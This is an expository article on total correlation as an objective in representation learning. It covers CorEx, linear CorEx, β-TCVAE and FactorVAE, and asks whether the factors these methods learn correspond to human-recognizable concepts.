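# Do total-correlation objectives in representation learning recover human-recognizable concepts?

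## What is total correlation, and when does a factor match a human concept?

Representation learning is a branch of machine learning that turns raw data, such as pixels, words or survey answers, into a smaller set of variables that are easier to work with. Many of its methods are unsupervised, which means the data has no labels and the method needs some other signal of which variables are worth learning. One candidate is total correlation (TC), which measures how far a set of variables is from being statistically independent. Several methods use TC as a training objective, and their designers often report that the resulting variables correspond to things people already have words for, such as a personality trait or the position of an object in a picture. Judging those reports requires some mathematics and a decision about what counts as a match.

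### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Total correlation is defined using entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before it is observed. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip of a two-headed coin has 0 bits. Joint entropy measures the uncertainty of several variables taken together. Separate flips of two fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits. A flip of one fair coin and a photograph of the result have a joint entropy of only 1 bit, because the result determines what the photograph shows.

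Mutual information is the sum of two variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy: I(X₁;X₂) = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁,X₂). It measures how much an observer learns about one variable by looking at the other. It is 0 for the two coins and 1 bit for the coin and its photograph.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. It gives the average number of extra bits needed to compress data from p with a code designed for q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Mutual information is a special case. It is the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent but each kept its own frequencies.

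### Total correlation

Total correlation extends mutual information from two variables to any number. Ver Steeg (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation*, gives both of its usual forms:

TC(X) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X) = D( p(x₁,…,xₙ) ‖ p(x₁)·…·p(xₙ) )

Here X stands for all the variables X₁ to Xₙ. Total correlation is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

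Most papers credit total correlation to Satosi Watanabe, who published on it in 1960. However, *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* notes that William McGill had described the same quantity in 1954 without naming it, while *Factorized Mutual Information Maximization* (2019) credits McGill with the name as well. Other authors call it multi-information or integration. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, find the name unfortunate because the quantity measures dependence in general and has no special connection to the correlation coefficient.

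Three fair bits that always agree have only two possible outcomes, 000 and 111. Each bit has an entropy of 1 bit, so the individual entropies sum to 3 bits, but the joint entropy is only 1 bit. The total correlation is therefore 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The KL form gives the same answer. Each of the two outcomes has probability 1/2 but would have probability 1/8 if the bits were independent, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 2. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) describes a third method, which adds the variables one at a time. The second bit shares 1 bit of information with the first, and the third shares 1 bit with the first two, which again sums to 2 bits.

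If an observer knows the shared value, none of the three bits is uncertain, so every entropy in the formula is 0, and so is the total correlation. The total correlation conditional on a variable Y is TC(X|Y) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|Y) − H(X|Y). When it is zero, Y accounts for all the dependence among the X's.

Total correlation also captures dependence that comparing variables in pairs would miss. Suppose two bits are independent coin flips, and a third is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Any two of the bits are independent, yet dit's *Total Correlation*, a manual page for an information theory software library, gives a total correlation of 1 bit for the three. Once one bit is known, the other two determine each other, so the conditional total correlation is still 1 bit.

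### Explaining dependence and removing it

Researchers have used total correlation in two different ways. One is to explain dependence among the observed variables. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) introduced correlation explanation (CorEx), a method that looks for latent factors, which are variables inferred from the data rather than observed directly. It looks for a factor Y that, when conditioned on, lowers the total correlation of the data X as far as possible, so it tries to maximise TC(X) − TC(X|Y). The paper's motivation is that correlated variables must have one or more common causes. This is not always true, since one observed variable may influence another. The objective is still well defined when no common cause exists, but the factor then summarises the data without identifying what produced them.

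The other use is to remove dependence among the latent factors themselves. Independent component analysis (ICA), the older example, looks for a transformation of the data that minimizes the total correlation of its outputs. The newer examples are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each data point as a distribution over latent factors and decode samples from it back into data. β-TCVAE (Chen and colleagues) and FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih, *Disentangling by Factorising*, 2018) both penalize the total correlation of the latent factors across the whole data set.

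For the three agreeing bits, both uses of total correlation lead to a factor that holds the shared bit. CorEx searches for a single factor that reduces the total correlation from 2 bits to 0, and the shared bit does that. An autoencoder with three latent factors might first copy each bit into its own factor, but then the factors would also have a total correlation of 2 bits. It can avoid the penalty and still reconstruct the data by keeping the shared bit in one factor and leaving the other two as noise.

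In richer data, removing dependence and explaining it can produce different factors, because removing dependence treats the underlying factors as independent, which explaining it need not do. Ver Steeg and Galstyan give the example of extraversion and agreeableness, which are correlated across people and so violate an assumption of ICA but not of CorEx. Ver Steeg's later formulation of CorEx, however, combines the two aims. A single layer minimises TC(X|Y) + TC(Y), which favours factors that explain the dependence in the data and are independent of each other.

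Each goal needs a second requirement to be meaningful. A factor that copied the entire data set would bring TC(X|Y) to zero, since nothing would remain uncertain, but it would explain nothing. CorEx prevents this by limiting how many values a factor can take. Kim and Mnih point out that latent factors can have zero total correlation while carrying no information about the data. They conclude that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient, and must be combined with good reconstruction.

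### Why anyone would expect human concepts

Total correlation is defined without reference to people. The expectation that people will recognize the resulting factors comes from two other ideas, the older of which is the physiologist Horace Barlow's. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that relays in the sensory nerves recode incoming messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. He found a similar idea in Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson, who held that concepts and laws of nature achieve "economy of thought" by bringing order to experience. For example, someone with the concept of a dog can expect fur, a bark and four legs to occur together, and does not have to register each separately. Watanabe applied his correlation analysis to concepts in *A Note on the Formation of Concept and of Association* (1961).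 In *Unsupervised Learning*, Barlow (1989) argued that redundancy in sensory messages provides the knowledge in the brain's maps and models of the world.

Barlow eventually dropped the emphasis on compression. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he pointed out that the two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, whereas the primary visual cortex alone probably has around a billion neurons, so redundancy must increase between them. He now thought the important aim was to make hidden redundancy explicit, and he grouped this with factor analysis and other techniques for finding hidden factors that account for data. CorEx attempts something close to this. Barlow also saw a benefit in elements that are active independently, because the frequency of any combination is then the product of the individual frequencies. This is also an argument for the autoencoder penalties. But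 Barlow was writing about what is useful to an animal with a lifetime of experience, and the redundancy in one set of photographs or questionnaires may not be the redundancy that shaped human vocabulary.

The second idea is that the world consists of separate factors of variation. A program that draws simple shapes has one setting for size, another for rotation and others for position, and changing one does not affect the others. Kim and Mnih assume that their data arise from a fixed number of independent factors. A code with one latent factor for each would then have zero total correlation. Researchers call such a code disentangled because its latent factors match the original factors one to one.

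The reasoning implies only that the right code has independent factors, but a method that enforces independence needs the converse, that a code with independent factors is the right one. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that no strong evidence linked independence to the right code when they began their experiments. Kim and Mnih describe their definition of disentanglement as simplistic because it excludes factors that are correlated or form a hierarchy, and they think it suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. This is a serious limitation for human concepts, which can be correlated, like height and weight, or hierarchical, like dog and spaniel.

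### What counts as a match

The most exact evidence comes from comparing latent factors with ground-truth factors, the quantities that a data set's creators varied and recorded. For dSprites, a collection of images of small two-dimensional shapes, Chen and colleagues used size (6 values), rotation (40 values) and position (32 values along each axis) as the known factors. Since these values are recorded for every image, anyone can calculate how much information a latent factor carries about rotation, for example. This works only where somebody controlled or recorded how the data came about, which excludes most data of interest.

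In other cases, researchers compare factors with categories that people already use. Psychologists wrote the fifty statements of a personality survey to measure five traits, donors of DNA samples come from known regions, and each post on a message board belongs to a board with a topic. These categories exist before the method runs, so nobody can tailor them to its output. However, a survey designed to contain five clusters is an easy test of whether a method can find five clusters. Selection is another weakness. On their DNA data, Ver Steeg and Galstyan labelled the latent variables that substantially matched a demographic variable, and readers learn much less about the others.

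The remaining standard is whether people can recognize a factor without being told what it should represent. An experimenter varies one latent factor, shows participants what changes, and checks whether they independently give it the same name. Researchers often inspect such image sequences themselves instead. Kim and Mnih consider such human judgement too slow and subjective for comparing algorithms, but they call it the only viable option when no ground truth exists. It is more subjective when the judge already knows which factors to hope for.

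Blind recognition is harder to arrange than the other tests, but it arguably comes closest to the real question. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a specific person. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. In their model, ground-truth factors produce an observation, and a machine and a human each describe it in their own variables. The human's concepts can differ from the ground-truth factors to any degree. In their example, biological processes that few people understand cause a ripe apple's appearance, while redness causes nothing but is a concept almost everyone can use. A method could therefore recover every ground-truth factor and still produce variables that no ordinary person would recognise.

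Marconato and colleagues propose a test, which they call name transfer, for whether a machine's variables match human concepts. Suppose a person has one knob for each concept and a display of the machine's variables. The person turns the "size" knob, sees which variable moves, and names it "size". For this to work, each variable must respond to only one concept, a condition they prove is equivalent to disentanglement. The variable must also, on average, always rise or always fall as the knob turns. Disentanglement alone does not guarantee this, because a variable could encode only size but have values so scrambled that tiny and huge objects sit next to each other, and the person could not make sense of it.

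Strict one-to-one matching can also be too restrictive. A model that stores position as an angle and a distance mixes the horizontal and vertical coordinates, but a person can still understand it, so the framework allows names to transfer to whole blocks of variables. How complicated the mixing can be depends on the person, so user studies are needed to determine the limit.

Agreement with labels can also mislead because a variable that matches its label may carry other information, a problem Marconato and colleagues discuss as concept leakage. For example, a network may learn shape and size from complete labels, but its variables for shape and size can still predict the object's position in the image.

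### The same information or the same axes

Two learners, such as a machine and a person, can agree in two senses. They may hold the same information, so that what either has learned can be derived from what the other has learned. They may also divide that information along the same axes, so that each variable in one has a counterpart in the other.

Suppose the world contains two independent fair bits, A and B. One learner stores A and B. Another stores A and a bit that records whether A and B differ. Both can reconstruct the world perfectly, both have two variables with a total correlation of zero, and each can calculate the other's variables from its own. But the second learner has no variable for B, and its "differ" bit alone has no mutual information with B.

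Chen and colleagues designed their disentanglement score, the mutual information gap (MIG), to detect this kind of difference, which they call a lack of axis-alignment. For each ground-truth factor, MIG takes the information that the most informative latent factor carries about it and subtracts the information that the second most informative one carries. It scales each difference to lie between 0 and 1, then averages over the ground-truth factors. The learner that stores A and B scores 1, while the other scores 0.5, the average of 1 for A and 0 for B. Chen and colleagues had rotation in mind, where a network records position along two diagonals instead of horizontally and vertically. Each variable then carries a fair amount of information about both directions but matches neither.

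The claim that different learners arrive at the same abstractions is therefore much stronger if it means that they share the same axes than if it means only that they encode the same information. Shared information is enough for a translator who can use all of a machine's variables at once, but matching a single word to a single variable also requires the axes, or at least the blocks, to agree.

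## How does correlation explanation find factors?

CorEx scores a candidate factor Y by the drop in total correlation, TC(X) − TC(X|Y), which Ver Steeg and Galstyan write as TC(X;Y). Maximising this score on a computer requires rearranging it and making several simplifications. These simplifications limit the kinds of concept CorEx can find.

### The objective for one factor

Writing out both terms of the score as entropies gives

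TC(X;Y) = [Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)] − [Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|Y) − H(X|Y)]

Knowing Y lowers the entropy of each variable Xᵢ by their mutual information, I(Xᵢ:Y), and lowers the joint entropy of the whole set by I(X:Y). The expression therefore simplifies to

TC(X;Y) = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ:Y) − I(X:Y)

The sum counts the information Y gives about each variable separately, and the last term subtracts the information Y gives about all of them together. Information about only one variable is counted once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Information that several variables share is counted several times but subtracted only once. For three bits that are always equal, a factor holding the shared bit scores 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits. If the three bits were independent, a factor that copied the first would score 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0.

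An older principle, InfoMax, maximises I(X:Y) alone, and Ver Steeg objects that a factor can satisfy it by memorising the data. Memorising noise does not raise the CorEx objective, and CorEx also limits each factor to k values, which prevents it from copying the data wholesale. Ver Steeg and Galstyan set k to 2 in all the experiments in their original paper.

In principle, the factor can be any probabilistic function of the data, so finding it means choosing p(y|x), the probability of each factor value y, for every possible input x. With 300 yes/no variables, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, and any data set could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

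### Several factors

Most data have more than one source of dependence, so CorEx uses several factors. A single factor could cover all the sources, but it would need a value for every combination of their settings, which is 1,024 values for ten two-valued sources. CorEx gives each factor Yⱼ its own group of observed variables, Gⱼ, and maximises the sum of the separate scores, Σⱼ TC(X_Gⱼ;Yⱼ). It chooses the groups and the factors together, and no variable may belong to two groups. This restriction makes the sum a lower bound on TC(X), the amount of dependence in the data.

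The sum tends to be highest with one factor for each source of dependence. Suppose six observed bits are all copies of one coin flip. A single factor for all six scores 6 − 1 = 5 bits, while splitting them evenly between two factors scores (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4 bits.

Keeping the groups separate is a strong assumption about concepts. A dog's size is a clue to both its breed and its age, but size could belong to only one of those groups. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data*, relaxed this restriction by letting a variable join a second group to the extent that the second factor adds information about it. They estimated that extent with a heuristic whose accuracy they had not determined. They applied the method to the monthly returns of 388 companies in the S&P 500 share index. The retailer Target had the largest overlap,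 with strong connections to one group containing department stores and another containing home improvement chains.

### The algorithm, step by step

To make the search practical, Ver Steeg and Galstyan replace group membership with a weight αᵢⱼ, which is 1 if variable i belongs to factor j's group and 0 if it does not. They then show that, for any fixed set of weights, the best factor must have the form

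p(yⱼ|x) = (1/Zⱼ(x)) · p(yⱼ) · Πᵢ [p(yⱼ|xᵢ) / p(yⱼ)]^αᵢⱼ

The formula multiplies the overall probability of the value yⱼ by one ratio for each variable in the group. Each ratio is above 1 if the variable's current value makes yⱼ more likely than usual and below 1 if it makes yⱼ less likely. Zⱼ(x) scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, take a factor that is "on" in half of all samples and has three variables in its group. Suppose each variable has a value that on its own makes "on" 80% likely. Each then contributes a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 to "on" and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 to "off". The products are 0.5 × 1.6³ ≈ 2.05 and 0.5 × 0.4³ ≈ 0.03, so the formula gives "on" a probability of about 98%, compared with 80% from any one variable alone.

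The formula is self-consistent, which means that the probabilities on the right are themselves averages of the one on the left. Nobody can solve it in a single step, so the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats:

1. It gives every sample random probabilities for each factor's value, and draws every weight at random between 1/2 and 1. At this stage every variable belongs partly to every factor.
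2. It estimates the marginals from the samples. These are the frequency of each factor value overall, p(yⱼ), and its frequency when a particular variable has a particular value, p(yⱼ|xᵢ).
3. From the marginals it calculates the mutual information between each variable and each factor.
4. It moves each weight 30% of the way towards a target, exp(γ[I(Xᵢ:Yⱼ) − maxⱼ I(Xᵢ:Yⱼ)]). The target is 1 for the factor that shares most information with the variable and lower for the others. The number γ rises as the factor explains more, so a soft assignment gradually hardens into membership of a single group.
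5. It applies the formula to recalculate each factor's probabilities for every sample.
6. It returns to the second step, and stops when the objective has almost ceased to change or after 1,000 rounds.

If the weights stay fixed, repeating the other steps never lowers the objective and always converges. According to the companion paper, there is no such guarantee when the weights are updated. The algorithm finds a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve but that may not be the best one. Two runs on the same data can therefore end with different factors if they start from different random guesses, which complicates any claim that the data alone determine the abstractions.

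The algorithm can handle many variables because it only needs the relation between one factor and one variable at a time, not the joint distribution of all the variables. With N samples, n variables and m factors, each round takes on the order of m × n × N operations. The number of samples needed to estimate each marginal to a given accuracy does not grow with n. An unoptimised version took about 12 minutes to process 20,000 variables on a 2012 laptop.

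The average logarithm of the normalising number Zⱼ(x) over the samples equals factor j's contribution to the objective, so researchers can use it to rank factors. In the example above, Z is 2.08 when all three variables favour "on" and 0.64 when one of them favours "off" just as strongly. Its logarithm is therefore positive when the variables agree and negative when they conflict. Researchers can also look at the value for a single sample. In the share data, the monthly values marked the 2008 crash as the most unusual event of the decade.

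### Unused factors and stacked layers

A user has to choose the number of factors, m, in advance, but choosing too many does little harm. Ver Steeg and Galstyan consider the extreme case of one factor for every variable. If the method used them all, each group would contain a single variable, which has no total correlation, so the objective would be zero. If any of the variables depend on each other, the method can score higher by using fewer factors. In a demonstration, they gave the algorithm ten factors for data with five real clusters and some unrelated variables. The rough structure appeared after ten rounds and the exact structure by the fiftieth. The surplus factors explained nothing, so the researchers could identify and discard them.

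The factors that remain may still be correlated. To explain that correlation, CorEx records the most likely value of each factor in each sample, then runs again with these values as a new data set. Repeating this builds a hierarchy, with narrow groupings at the bottom and broad ones at the top. Recording only the most likely value discards any uncertainty about it, but little is lost because in practice the learned factors are almost deterministic functions of the data.

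The companion paper shows that the correlations explained by each layer add up to a lower bound on TC(X), so a user can stop adding layers when the increase becomes negligible. For discrete data whose hierarchy ends in a single top factor, there is also an upper bound, which exceeds the lower one by the uncertainty that remains about each variable given the layer above. If every layer perfectly predicts the one below, the two bounds are equal and the hierarchy accounts for all the dependence.

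Ver Steeg and Galstyan tested the lower bound on generated data whose total correlation they knew. They generated four independent hidden bits, took 100 noisy readings of each, and drew only 100 samples. The algorithm's estimate came within one per cent of the true total correlation after three rounds. They then made the fourth hidden variable the sum of the first two, and the version of the algorithm that allows overlapping groups correctly assigned the fourth set of readings to the factors for both the first and second bits.

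### The test on a synthetic tree

The original paper compared the method with others on data from an artificial tree. A hidden root bit influences eight hidden branch bits, each of which differs from the root a third of the time. Each branch has c observed leaves. A leaf shows its branch's value with probability 2/c and otherwise shows a symbol for "erased". On average, two leaves per branch carry information in a given sample, regardless of c. As c grows, a single leaf becomes almost useless for inferring its branch's value.

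The task was to sort the leaves by branch. Ver Steeg and Galstyan measured success with the adjusted Rand index, which averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for a perfect grouping. They compared CorEx with other methods, including k-means, spectral clustering, principal component analysis, independent component analysis (ICA) and a simple neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. All the methods did fairly well with a small or medium number of leaves. As the number grew, the other methods got worse and only CorEx continued to recover the branches. ICA and hierarchical clustering were the next best.

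The result shows that the objective can combine evidence from many weak clues, but the test conditions suited CorEx. The data came from a tree with separate groups, which is exactly the structure CorEx assumes, and several of the competing methods ran with default settings. The paper also left out the algorithms designed specifically for latent trees, citing running times that grow at least with the square of the number of variables.

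### How CorEx differs from ICA

CorEx looks for factors that make its inputs independent of each other once the factors are known, whereas ICA transforms its inputs into outputs that are independent of each other. Consider ten thermometers in one room, each with its own random error. A typical ICA would produce ten outputs, perhaps one for the temperature and nine for combinations of errors. CorEx would look for a single factor, the temperature, because once it is known, the readings differ only by their independent errors. If the thermometers were in ten unrelated places, their readings would already be independent, so CorEx would find no factors and ICA could return the readings unchanged.

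In the synthetic tree, the eight branch bits are correlated because they all depend on the root, and any two of them agree 5/9 of the time. A method that requires independent outputs cannot reproduce them exactly, while CorEx can recover the branches first and leave their correlation for the next layer. Similarly, Ver Steeg considers ICA "intrinsically shallow" because once its outputs are independent, a further layer has no dependence left to explain.

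However, the contrast is less sharp when one layer has several factors that may share variables. The companion paper proves that the correlation such factors explain splits into two parts:

TC(X;Y) = TC(Y) + [Σᵢ I(Xᵢ:Y) − Σⱼ I(Yⱼ:X)]

CorEx maximises a lower bound on TC(X) − TC(X|Y) − TC(Y). Since TC(X) is fixed, maximising the expression itself is the same as minimising TC(X|Y) + TC(Y), which is Ver Steeg's later formulation. The TC(Y) term, which independent component analysis (ICA) also minimises, penalises correlated factors. CorEx can still learn such factors, but only if they explain enough of the data to outweigh the penalty.

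Research on ICA has continued alongside CorEx. *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (2026) still minimises the total correlation of the outputs, but uses a neural network instead of a linear transformation.

### Dependence that appears only in combination

CorEx relies on each variable carrying some information about its factor by itself. The earlier example, in which a third bit records whether two others differ (X₃ = X₁ XOR X₂), does not meet this condition because every pair of bits is independent.

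A factor that copies any one of the three bits explains none of their 1 bit of total correlation, so it scores 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0. A factor that copies both X₁ and X₂ determines all three bits and explains the full bit of total correlation, scoring 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. But this factor needs four values, one for each possible outcome, so it explains the data only by reproducing them in full.

Limiting the factor to two values rules that out. A two-valued factor can still explain some of the dependence; for instance, one that is "on" only when all three bits are 0 explains about 0.12 bits. But even the best such factor leaves most of the dependence unexplained and corresponds to none of the three bits.

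Adding a second factor would solve the problem in theory. If Y₁ copies X₁ and Y₂ copies X₂, together they determine all three variables, and the expression in brackets above equals 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The practical algorithm misses this because it measures the information between X₃ and one factor at a time, which is zero for both factors. It therefore gives the pair a score of 2 − 2 = 0, the same as having no factors. The choice of X₁ and X₂ would also be arbitrary, since X₁ and X₃ would work equally well.

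In information theory, synergy is information that only a combination of variables provides, and *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) treats XOR as the standard example. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021) warn in *Discovering Higher-Order Interactions Through Neural Information Decomposition* that models biased towards simpler relationships can easily mistake synergistic data for noise. They trained neural networks that could distinguish synergistic data from noise in synthetic datasets where many other unsupervised models could not.

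Whether a method that pools separate clues can find a human concept depends on the concept. Fur, barking and four legs each suggest a dog even when observed alone, so such a method can find the concept of a dog. People also easily understand "exactly one of the two switches is on", but the state of one switch gives no hint of whether that is true, so the method can miss it.

### Linear CorEx

The original algorithm handles discrete variables. *Fast structure learning with modular regularization* (Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues, 2019) presents linear CorEx, a version for continuous data. It assumes the data follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, in which correlations between pairs of variables capture all the dependence. Each factor is a weighted sum of the observed variables plus noise.

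The method minimises TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) and adds a preference for modular solutions, in which each observed variable depends on exactly one factor. This preference comes from a theorem that a Gaussian model is modular if and only if TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) = 0 and TC(Y|Xᵢ) = 0 for every observed variable Xᵢ. The second condition means that the factors remain independent of each other given the value of any one observed variable.

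If factors must stay independent given the observed variables, no observed variable can have two factors as parents. Suppose talent and effort are independent across students and both raise exam marks. Among students with the same mark, the less talented must have worked harder, so talent and effort are correlated within that group. A variable with only one parent does not create this kind of dependence.

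In practice the algorithm predicts each variable from the factors as if the model were modular, and tries to reduce the prediction error. If the model is not modular, this assumption makes the predictions worse, and the extra error acts as a penalty. Assuming modularity also avoids inverting a large matrix. The computation time for each step is again proportional to m × n × N, whereas the time for graphical lasso, a standard method for estimating relationships among many variables, grows at least with the cube of n. Ver Steeg and colleagues could therefore run linear CorEx on brain scans with more than 100,000 measurement points.

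Oddly, the algorithm worked better on weak correlations in noisy data than on strong, nearly noiseless ones, which seemed to trap it in poor local optima. The researchers therefore added noise to the data at first and removed it over seven rounds.

Modularity also affects whether the method finds the same axes as another learner. In ordinary factor analysis, rotated factors fit the data equally well, so "talent" and "effort" fit no better than two mixtures of them. But if each test measures only one of the two, a rotation would generally make every test depend on both factors, and linear CorEx would penalise it. The assumption that each variable has one parent therefore selects the axes. Where that assumption matches how people divide up a subject, as in a questionnaire with separate questions for each trait, the factors have a good chance of being recognisable. Ver Steeg and colleagues acknowledge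 that this bias towards modular models will not suit every domain. *Efficient Covariance Estimation from Temporal Data* (2019), which extends the method to data that change over time, stresses that linear CorEx fits approximately modular models and does not force every variable to have a single parent.

In the main synthetic test, the researchers examined whether having more variables helps. With the number of factors fixed, each extra variable adds information about the same hidden factors. The researchers derived a lower bound on the number of samples needed, which falls as variables are added. They then generated 300 samples from a modular model with 64 factors and very noisy variables. According to the bound, no method could reliably recover the groups with fewer than 576 variables. As the number of variables increased, a few rival methods improved slightly, but only linear CorEx approached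 a perfect grouping. It also kept improving with more variables when the researchers broke its assumptions, either by correlating the factors or by giving variables an average of about one extra parent each.

The results were less one-sided in an earlier version of the work, *Low Complexity Gaussian Latent Factor Models and a Blessing of Dimensionality* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2017), which also tested a method designed for latent trees, the kind of rival missing from the 2014 test. That method clearly won when there were few variables but fell behind when there were many. Even linear CorEx needed far more variables than the theoretical minimum, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan did not know whether that minimum was too optimistic or linear CorEx could be improved.

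A second synthetic test measured how well each method estimated the covariances between variables, using either 8 groups of 16 variables or 32 groups of 4. Linear CorEx was best in most cases, but it was slightly worse than the best method when there were many small groups and no more than 16 samples.

### Later versions

Several variants of correlation explanation remove some of its restrictions. In his 2017 review, Ver Steeg lists one for biological data that accepts continuous variables and missing values, and another that exploits the sparsity of word counts. He also lists the "information sieve", which extracts one factor, removes its influence from the data and then looks for the next. He judged the version of the sieve for discrete data impractical for most real problems. A nonlinear version of the objective uses an autoencoder.

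Recent work has mostly applied the existing objective to new problems. *STED*, a 2026 method for studying gene regulation, groups genes into topics using the same sum of TC scores and nearly the same soft assignment rule as the 2014 paper. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) uses total correlation only as a measurement. It trains an autoencoder on models of many interacting particles, then calculates the conditional total correlation of the data given the latent factors. Any value above zero indicates dependence that the autoencoder has not captured.

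The extension most directly relevant to human concepts changes the input to CorEx. *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* (Xie, Khot and colleagues, 2025) starts with a user's goal, such as learning what kinds of film people like. A language model reads each document and writes short descriptions of relevant properties. A second model estimates how well each property fits every document. Linear CorEx then groups the properties that tend to occur together, so each factor comes with a list of phrases that people can read.

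To test the groupings, the researchers showed people ten properties from one factor, asked them to identify a common topic, and counted the properties that did not belong. For conversations about films, an average of 1.66 properties did not belong, compared with 5.0 for BERTopic, an established method that groups keywords. For summaries of American legislation, the averages were 1.62 and 3.62. These are good scores, but total correlation explains only part of them. The language model had already expressed the data in human terms before CorEx processed them, and BERTopic's judges saw single keywords, which are harder to interpret than phrases.

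## How do β-TCVAE and FactorVAE make factors independent?

β-TCVAE and FactorVAE both start from the standard training objective of a variational autoencoder (VAE) and put extra weight on one part of it, the total correlation of the latent factors.

### The variational autoencoder and β-VAE

A VAE consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent factor. These define a Gaussian distribution over codes, q(z|x), where a code z is a list of values for all the factors. The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and outputs the probability of each possible image, p(x|z). The model also has a prior, p(z), which is a distribution over codes that doesn't depend on the image. Under the prior, the factors are usually independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

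Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log probability that the model gives to the training images, but calculating it means summing over every possible code. VAEs instead maximise a quantity that can never exceed it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − D( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The E stands for an average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second term is a KL divergence, a penalty that grows as an image's codes move away from the prior. A factor that doesn't depend on the image keeps a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it adds no penalty. A factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1 adds about 1.7 bits. Training therefore favors storing information only where it improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the penalty.

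In 2017, Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. This often produced well-disentangled factors on image data sets but made the reconstructions worse. It was also unclear why penalizing each image's codes more heavily should separate the factors.

### Splitting the KL term

Chen and colleagues answered this by splitting the KL term, averaged over the training set, into three parts. They number the N training images and write q(z|n) for the code distribution of image n. The aggregated posterior, q(z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(z|n), is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. The average KL term is

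E[ log q(z|n) − log p(z) ]

To this they add and subtract two quantities, log q(z) and log Πⱼ q(zⱼ). The product Πⱼ q(zⱼ) is the distribution the codes would have if the factors were independent but each kept its own frequencies. The prior treats the factors as independent, so log p(z) is a sum with one term per factor, and the expression regroups as

(1/N) Σₙ D( q(z|n) ‖ p(z) ) = I(z;n) + D( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ D( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

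The first part, the index-code mutual information, measures how much information a code carries about which image it came from. It cannot exceed log₂ N, which is about 19.5 bits for the 737,280 images of dSprites. The second is the total correlation of the latent factors. The third, the dimension-wise KL, measures how far each factor's own distribution over the data set departs from the prior.

Suppose a VAE has two latent factors whose codes, over the whole data set, follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the total correlation of any Gaussian as ½(log |diag Σ| − log |Σ|), where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances, diag Σ keeps only the variances, and the bars denote a determinant. Here the first determinant is 1 and the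 second is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so

TC = −½ log₂(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.74 bits

The dimension-wise KL is zero, because each factor on its own matches the prior exactly.

Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees replaces them with their scaled sum and scaled difference, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The total correlation falls to zero, but the dimension-wise KL rises to 0.74 bits because the variances no longer match the prior. β-VAE penalizes the original and rotated codes equally, while a method that puts extra weight only on total correlation penalizes the rotated code less.

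### Why penalise only the middle term?

β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β, including the index-code mutual information. This is the source of its poor reconstructions, because a code that reveals less about which image it came from gives the decoder less to work with. Kim and Mnih add that if β is too high, the code no longer contains enough information to recover the underlying factors at all. Disentanglement is therefore best at some intermediate β, where reconstruction is already worse than in an ordinary VAE.

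Chen and colleagues' general objective gives each part its own weight:

E[log p(x|z)] − α I(z;n) − β TC(z) − γ Σⱼ D( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

β-TCVAE sets α and γ to 1, as in an ordinary VAE, and raises only β. FactorVAE keeps the whole ELBO and subtracts an additional γ·TC(z), so its γ has a different meaning from the one above. The two objectives are the same when β = 1 + γ. β-TCVAE remains in use: *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) applies it to simulated fluid flows, and *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) uses its loss as a baseline for a newer method.

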